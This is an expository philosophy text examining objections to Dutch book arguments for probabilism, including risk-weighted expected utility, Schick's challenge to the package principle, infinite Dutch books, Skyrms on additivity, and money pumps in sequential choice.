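Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows for such preferences. It gives each person a risk function r, which turns the probability of doing better into a weight. Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that the weight on an outcome depends on both its own probability and the probability of getting something strictly better. The value of a simple bet is the value of the worse result plus r(p) times the difference in value between the two results, where p is the credence in the better one. If r(p) = p, this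 is ordinary expected utility. One of Buchak's examples is r(p) = p², which gives more weight to the worse result.

Suppose a person with this risk function has credence 1/2 in heads, and the stake is one unit of utility, so the value of money doesn't affect the example.

- If she buys the bet at price x, she gets −x at worst and one unit more if the coin lands heads. The value is −x + 0.25, so she will pay at most 0.25.
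- If she sells it at price y, she gets y − 1 at worst and one unit more if the coin lands tails. The value is y − 1 + 0.25, so she will accept no less than 0.75.

Someone now offers her a bet on heads and a bet on tails, each at 0.4. Each is worth −0.15 to her, so she refuses both, although together they would cost her 0.8 and pay 1, a sure gain of 0.2. Her credences are coherent, but her betting prices still differ from them even though the bets pay in utility.

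The same caution can protect someone whose credences are *incoherent*. Suppose the person with credences of 0.4 in horse A, 0.4 in horse B and 0.7 in "A or B" also has credences of 0.6 that each horse will lose and 0.3 that neither will win. With r(p) = p² and a stake of one unit, she will pay at most 0.16 for each of the first two bets and will sell the third for no less than 0.91. At these prices, she would profit from the trades the bookie made before. No set of bets on the race that she finds acceptable one by one can be a Dutch book. A risk-neutral person with coherent credences of 0.35 in A, 0.35 in B and 0.3 in neither would accept every bet she accepts, and by the converse theorem those bets cannot guarantee that person a loss.

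Bets paid in Savage's lottery tickets handle risk aversion better than bets paid in utility. The person either wins the single prize or doesn't, and even a cautious person prefers a higher chance of winning. She will therefore be indifferent between 50 tickets out of 100 and a bet that pays all 100 if the coin lands heads. Neth instead finds the person's risk function from events she regards as equally likely, then uses it to work out her credences from her prices. If r(p) = p², a price of 0.25 indicates a credence of 0.5. But the ticket calculation assumes that her credences in heads and tails add up to 1, and Neth assumes a probability function from the start. Both methods measure credences that are already coherent, while an argument for probabilism has to deal with people whose credences may not be.

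A defender could instead say that weighting risk in Buchak's way is irrational. *Rational risk-aversion* (2024) objects that the theory violates Betweenness, the principle that if you are indifferent between two options, you should not mind leaving the choice between them to chance. The person with r(p) = p² is indifferent between a sure 0.25 and a free bet on heads. If a second fair coin decides which of them she gets, she faces a 1/4 chance of nothing, a 1/2 chance of 0.25 and a 1/4 chance of 1, which she values at only 0.1875. It seems strange to pay to avoid a toss between two things one likes equally. But the paper also finds ordinary expected utility theory too restrictive, so it offers little help to a defender who needs prices to equal credences.

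### The expected utility objection

Brian Hedden's objection applies even to people who are neutral about risk and value every dollar equally. If the person who gave credence 0.6 to both rain and no rain maximizes expected utility, she will pay at most 50 cents for each $1 bet, so the two bets don't guarantee her a loss. In general, her price for a $1 bet is her credence in the proposition divided by the sum of her credences in it and its negation. But the person with the two horses still loses her 10 cents if she is neutral about risk and her credences in each proposition and its negation add up to 1, as supposed above, because maximizing expected utility then gives her the original prices.

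Pettigrew offers two replies. One is that a person with incoherent credences may set prices either by expected utility or by multiplying credence and stake. The person above may then pay 60 cents for each bet and lose 20 cents for certain, and Pettigrew holds that credences which even *permit* this are irrational. He admits that intuitions about the second rule are mixed. It would have someone with credence 0.99 in a proposition and 0.99 in its negation pay £98 for a £100 bet on the proposition, which seems foolish when she is just as confident that she will lose. But suppose Dima has credence 0.01 in rain, Esther has credence 0.99, and both have credence 0 in no rain. By expected utility, both should pay anything up to £100 for a £100 bet on rain, yet Dima is surely entitled to refuse to pay £99.

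Pettigrew's other reply keeps expected utility but doesn't use a Dutch book. He proves that unless a person's credences are a probability function, or one scaled down by a constant factor, some option will have higher expected utility for her than another that is better whatever happens. For example, the person with credence 0.6 in both H and not-H might face a choice between a gift of $10 and a gamble that pays $9 if H and $9.10 if not. If she is certain of tautologies, the gift has an expected utility of 10. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.6 × 9 + 0.6 × 9.10, or 10.86, so she takes the gamble and is worse off either way.

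She could avoid the loss by dividing the possibilities into H and not-H for both options. She would then value the gift at 12 and choose it. Pettigrew's calculation uses a different division for each option, and he notes elsewhere in the paper that incoherent credences can support opposite bets depending on how one divides the possibilities. According to Pettigrew, Hedden treats such conflicts as a sign that the credences are irrational. If so, she is at fault even if she always finds the division that avoids the loss, but then the conflict is enough to show that her credences are irrational, and the argument doesn't need a sure loss.

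The theorem also doesn't cover people whose credences are all too low by the same factor, such as someone with 0.45 in heads, 0.45 in tails and 0.9 in "heads or tails". Maximizing expected utility never leads her to choose the worse option. To cover her case, Pettigrew returns to the rule that a bet's price is credence times stake, but only for cases like Dima's, where the credence in the negation is 0. Her credence that the coin will land neither way is 0, so the rule applies and she will sell a $1 bet on "heads or tails" for 90 cents.

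## Must several bets be worth the sum of their separate values?

Suppose a person's price for each single bet does match her credence. The bookie still needs her to take three bets on the horses, and she has only priced them separately, at 40, 40 and 70 cents. In "Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps" (1986), the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that she need not accept the bookie's sum of those prices as her price for all three. Kyburg had made the same point in 1978 alongside his case for refusing the bets, but Schick built a whole argument on it.

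This objection targets the package principle, which Hájek does not state among his four premises. The blog post *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* includes it as an explicit premise: if someone ought to pay X for one bet and Y for another, she ought to pay X + Y for both.

### Schick's objection

Schick considers how much a thing adds to what a person already has. Let v(A) be the value to her of holding the bet on horse A, and v(A and B) the value of holding both bets. The incremental value of the first bet, given the second, is

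v(A/B) = v(A and B) − v(B).

Her values are *independent* if holding one bet makes no difference to what the other adds, so that v(A/B) = v(A). They are *additive* if v(A and B) = v(A) + v(B). These conditions are equivalent. Since v(A/B) is defined as v(A and B) − v(B), independence means that v(A and B) − v(B) = v(A), and adding v(B) to both sides gives additivity. Subtracting v(B) from both sides of the additivity equation gives independence. The package principle therefore assumes that no bet affects what another is worth, but many ordinary goods do affect each other's value, as when a left shoe is worth little without the right one.

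In the horse example, the two separate bets together pay the same as a single bet on "A or B", which she values at 70 cents. If she values the pair at 70 cents too, then once she holds the bet on A, the bet on B adds only 70 − 40 = 30 cents, so she refuses when the bookie asks 40 for it. If he lowers the price to 30, she pays 70 cents in all and gets 70 back by selling him the bet on "A or B". She then breaks even whatever happens in the race, and her credence in B is 0.4 throughout.

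Changing the order of the trades doesn't help the bookie. Suppose that after selling her the bet on A for 40 cents, he asks to buy the bet on "A or B". Selling it would leave her owing a dollar if B wins, which she counts as a liability of 40 cents. The value of her holding would fall from 40 cents to minus 40, so she asks for 80 cents. She then pays 40 cents for the bet on B, which cancels the liability, and her net payment is 40 − 80 + 40 = 0. In general, if she prices each bet by the difference it makes to the value of her whole holding, and a cent is always worth a cent to her, her net payment equals the value of her final holding minus the value of her initial one. This is zero when the bets cancel out, because they leave her with the holding she started with.

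Armendt criticizes telling the story in stages, since the Dutch book argument concerns a person's evaluations at one time. But he accepts that the objection doesn't depend on the stages. She can, at a single moment, value the bet on A at 40 cents, the bet on B at 40 cents and the pair at 70 cents.

Schick concludes that either the agent's credences are improper or her values are not independent. If her values are independent, the pair is worth 80 cents to her, and the mismatch with her price of 70 cents for "A or B" must come from her credences. If they aren't, she may value the pair at 70 cents too, and then there is no mismatch. A defender of the Dutch book argument therefore has to show that her values are independent before blaming her credences.

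A defender could replace additivity with the weaker assumption that bets acceptable separately are also acceptable together, whatever the package's exact value. This would be enough to make the book, but Schick's reasoning applies here too. A person who values the pair at 70 cents can accept either bet alone at 40 cents and still refuse to pay 80 cents for both.

Schick conceded that his objection doesn't affect arguments that use only one bet, such as those for non-negativity and normalization. He still thought incoherence in credences was a fault, but for other reasons.

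### Bets that interfere with each other

Armendt gives an example in which two bets are sensibly valued at less than the sum of their separate values. A man has $2 and wants to get home. The bus costs $1, but he would rather take a cab, which costs $6. Someone offers him a bet on a fair die in which he gains $6 if it lands on six and loses $1 otherwise. He accepts, since he can still take the bus if he loses. He would also accept the same bet on a five, if it were the only one. But he won't take both, because if he loses both he will have to walk.

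We can say the walk is worth 0 to him, the bus 1 and the cab 2, ignoring any change left over.

| Choice | Chance of cab | Chance of bus | Chance of walking | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bet | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bet on six only | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 | 7/6 |
| Bets on five and six | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Either bet alone improves his prospects by 1/6, but the two together worsen them by 1/3. On average, each bet gains him about 17 cents and the pair gains him about 33, so the cash values do add up. His credences about the die are coherent, and he is maximizing expected utility. On these assumptions, anyone who prefers the cab to the bus, but thinks it less than three times as good, will take either bet alone but refuse the pair.

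A package can also be worth more than the sum of its bets' separate values. Hájek imagines two bets whose prizes are each too small to buy a bus ticket but together are enough. Prizes can't combine this way when someone buys bets on two horses that can't both win, since at most one bet pays. The losses can still combine, as they do for the man with the die.

Paying the bets in utility solves the problem in both examples, because the payoffs then include the value of the ride home. It doesn't help with another of Hájek's examples, in which placing one bet changes the chance of winning the other, rather than the payoff. He is confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates him betting on politics. Suppose his credence that she is in a good mood is 0.8, but would be 0.3 if he bet on Labour. A bet that pays $1 if she is in a good mood is then worth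 80 cents on its own, but only 30 cents alongside a bet on Labour.

A defender could exclude such bets from the argument, but Hájek thinks this leads to a dilemma. A person's only violations of the axioms might involve propositions like these, and without the bets that would exploit her, the Dutch book theorem is false. If the defender instead limits the conclusion to propositions whose bets don't interfere, the argument falls short of probabilism, which treats every violation as irrational, including those about elections and moods.

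Schwarz, in *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, tries to avoid this problem by assuming that if the axioms govern the credences that bets don't affect, they govern the rest too. This is plausible, because a rule of consistency shouldn't depend on what the beliefs are about. He adds that someone who violates additivity for one pair of propositions tends to violate it for many others, so it would be hard to confine the violations to credences that bets do affect.

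To address the package principle, Schwarz imagines a counterpart to the incoherent person, with the same credences but different desires. When she is offered a bet, she cares only about the money she will make on that bet. She therefore buys both horse bets, sells the third and loses 10 cents. Schwarz argues that the fault must lie in her credences, because her desires are merely odd and she always maximizes expected utility. But he has some doubts about the premise that her choices are irrational. She doesn't care about her total wealth, so it isn't clear why losing money overall should count against her. If she did care about it, it would be unclear why she takes all three bets.

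### Infinitely many bets

The package principle seems least plausible when there are infinitely many bets. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) describes several cases in which each of infinitely many choices seems good but together they are disastrous. In the best known, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. God will expel her from the Garden if and only if she eats infinitely many. Above all she wants to stay, and after that she wants as much apple as possible. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off eating any given one, since a single piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one. But if she eats them all, she will be expelled.

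Another of their cases uses ordinary bets on a fair coin, tossed until it lands tails. The first bet gains $3 if tails first comes up on toss 1, and loses $1 if tails never comes up, which has probability 0. The second loses $4 if tails first comes up on toss 1 and gains $9 if it does so on toss 2. The third loses $10 on toss 2 and gains $21 on toss 3, and so on. Each bet has a positive average payoff; the second is worth −4 × 1/2 + 9 × 1/4, or 25 cents. But someone who takes them all always loses a dollar, because the gain on one bet is a dollar less than the loss on the next. Her credences are coherent and she values every dollar equally.

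Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that a person can be perfectly rational and still be open to an infinite Dutch book. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* makes a similar point about people like Eve, who can lose money through repeated trades although their preferences have no obvious defect. These cases seriously weaken the Dutch book argument for countable additivity, the extension of the third axiom to infinitely many propositions, because that argument needs infinitely many bets. They weaken the argument for the basic axioms much less, because it never needs more than three. But they show that the package principle isn't simply a truth of logic.

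### Do expected utilities add?

Skyrms thinks most counterexamples to additivity come from confusing two ways of combining bets. The *physical aggregate* of two bets pays the goods from both. The *mathematical aggregate* pays, in each possible case, the sum of the two payoffs' utilities. A bet that pays a sow and a boar may be worth more than the sum of the values of a bet that pays the sow and a bet that pays the boar, presumably because the animals can breed. In that case, additivity fails for the physical aggregate. Skyrms says using this failure against additivity in general is a little like trying to refute arithmetic by noting that a quart of water and a quart of alcohol don't make two quarts of liquid.

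For mathematical aggregates, he derives additivity from two principles:

1. A sure payoff of a given utility has that expected utility.
2. Replacing a bet in an aggregate with another of the same expected utility leaves the expected utility of the aggregate unchanged.

Suppose one bet has an expected utility of 3 and another 5. By the first principle, sure payoffs of 3 and 5 have the same expected utilities as the bets. By the second, we can substitute them for the bets without changing the value of the aggregate. The two sure payoffs together are a sure payoff of 8, so the aggregate of the bets is also worth 8.

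The argument relies mainly on the second principle. It implies that a bet's contribution to a package depends only on its own expected utility, which is close to the independence that Schick questioned. Skyrms finds it hard to see how anyone could attack the principle, since payoffs in utility can't interact except by addition. But the cautious person with the risk function r(p) = p² rejects it. She values a one-unit bet on heads at 0.25, and a one-unit bet on tails at the same amount. If we replace both bets with sure payoffs of 0.25, she has 0.5. But the two bets together are worth 1 to her, because their risks cancel out and she gets one unit for certain, even though their payoffs don't interact.

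Skyrms also has an argument for people who doubt the second principle. Suppose a person is indifferent between a bet that pays one unit if some proposition is true and a bet that pays one unit if it is false, and doesn't otherwise care whether it is true. She tosses a fair coin to decide which bet she gets. Whether the proposition is true or false, she has a 1/2 chance of winning, so the gamble is worth 1/2. However the coin lands, she will hold one of two bets that she values equally, so each bet must also be worth 1/2, and her probabilities for the proposition and its negation add up to 1. But someone who gives low credence to both, as the Dempster–Shafer theory allows, can reply that the coin makes a difference. Before the toss she has a known 1/2 chance of winning, and afterwards she has a bet on something she knows little about.

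Skyrms concludes that criticism of the Dutch book argument, "if it is to be more than superficial", must question utility theory too. This seems right about the man with the cab, whose choices utility theory explains. But some critics are willing to question utility theory. Utility theory also gives less guidance about incoherent people than Skyrms needs, because of Pettigrew's point about dividing up the possibilities. If the person with the horses considers A, B and neither, her two bets have an expected payoff of 80 cents. If she considers only "A or B" and neither, it is 70 cents. To make her values add up, one has to tell her to use the first division.

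### The same option or not?

Armendt's charge of divided-mind inconsistency also seems to require additivity. To see how much of it consistency alone can supply, he sets out two equalities, which for the horses are:

v(A) + v(B) = v(A and B) = v("A or B").

Consistency guarantees only the second equality. The pair and the single bet pay the same in every case, whereas the bet on A, the bet on B and the pair are three different options. Armendt agrees that no principle of consistency requires the pair's value to equal the sum of the other two. The charge of inconsistency therefore applies to someone who values the pair at 80 cents and the single bet at 70, but not to someone who values both at 70.

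He defends the first equality by asking why anyone would deny it once the bets pay in units of real value. The most natural reason is that two losses together seem worse than the sum of the two taken separately. But then a single loss of twice the size should also seem more than twice as bad. Someone who worries about losing both a dollar bet on a five and a dollar bet on a six should also hesitate to double her stake on the six. So she should already have objected to the assumption that her odds stay the same as the stakes grow.

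Armendt bases that assumption on the view that a person's degree of belief doesn't depend on what is at stake. A sailor has the same degree of belief that there will be a storm tomorrow whether she is thinking about her umbrella or about losing her boat and her life. If so, a critic who denies additivity for this reason is rejecting the whole approach to belief, and hasn't found a fallacy in the argument. That conclusion is too strong because, as Maher's coin example suggests, a critic can hold belief fixed and give up only its link with prices.

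Armendt admits that his reply covers only packages worth *less* than the sum of their parts. A person might value a package at more than the sum because it gives her a better chance of winning, and his assumptions about stakes don't rule this out. He gives the example of someone who will pay more for one broad insurance policy than for two narrower ones that together cover the same risks. He thinks such cases do little harm unless someone can show that they are pervasive.

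If it is rational to treat risk as the later theory of risk-weighted utility does, one can deny additivity without letting belief, or even betting odds, depend on the stakes. With r(p) = p² and coherent credences of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, a person values one-unit bets on the mutually exclusive propositions A and B at 0.16 each, and a bet on "A or B" at 0.64. Doubling the stakes in utility doubles all three values, so her odds stay the same. But the bets on A and B together pay the same as the bet on "A or B", so she values them together at twice the sum of their separate values.

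Armendt also admits that an appeal to utility theory may not settle the matter. Expected utilities add up in a representation theorem, but theorists choose the axioms partly to get that result. He quotes the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who said of one of his own axioms, "The axiom is there because we need it". A critic who doubts that values are additive can doubt the axiom too. Armendt still thinks the theorem and the Dutch book argument can support each other, with the bets showing why we should interpret the theorem's probability function as a measure of belief.

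### Money pumps and separate decisions

Gustafsson (2022) defends each of the axioms of expected utility theory using money pumps, which are series of trades that return a person to where she started with less money. Suppose someone prefers Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z. She starts with X and pays a cent to swap it for Y, another to swap Y for Z and a third to swap Z for X. She then has X again and is three cents poorer.

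Schick raised the same objection here. The third trade may be worth a cent on its own, but she can see that she began with X. The trade's value to her may depend on the trades she has already made, so she can refuse it.

Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, considers a person who looks ahead instead. If the offers stop as soon as she refuses one, she can protect herself. She knows that she would accept the third trade, so when offered the second she is choosing between keeping Y and ending up with X at a cost of three cents. She prefers Y, so she stops there, having paid one cent.

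But suppose there are three rounds and the trader repeats any offer she refuses. In the last round she will trade whatever she holds, since she always prefers the next item. So in the second round, trading will leave her one step further round the circle than refusing would, which she prefers. The same is true in the first round, so she trades all three times and ends up with X, three cents poorer. Looking ahead therefore doesn't prevent the loss if she makes each decision separately.

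Rabinowicz thinks Dutch books work in the same way. A person who can do the arithmetic and prefers more money to less will lose for certain only if she decides on the bets one by one. If she considers the three horse bets as a single package, she won't take all three. He rejects Skyrms's earlier suggestion that she must be logically confused, because values can fail to add up without any logical mistake. For example, a knife may be more useful than a fork on its own, but someone who already has a knife gains more from a fork than from a second knife. A Dutch book with only one bet is an exception, since there is nothing to combine. To accept that bet, she must either fail to notice that it is on a logical truth or not mind losing.

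On this view, the Dutch book argument only advises people to obey the axioms if they are going to decide on bets separately. That advice is still useful, because people can't consider everything at once, and it is especially hard to make today's decisions together with next year's. Rabinowicz therefore thinks that such arguments are stronger when the bets come at different times. The philosopher Isaac Levi thinks they are stronger when all the bets are available at once, because the person can then refuse them all, and it is irrational to choose something worse. When the bets come at different times, she can only predict her later choices, so she can never choose now to refuse them all.

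Rabinowicz replies that a person who is offered all the bets at once can be led into a sure loss only if she ignores the other bets when she considers each one. In the two-horse example, she only has to add 40 and 40 and compare the total with 70.
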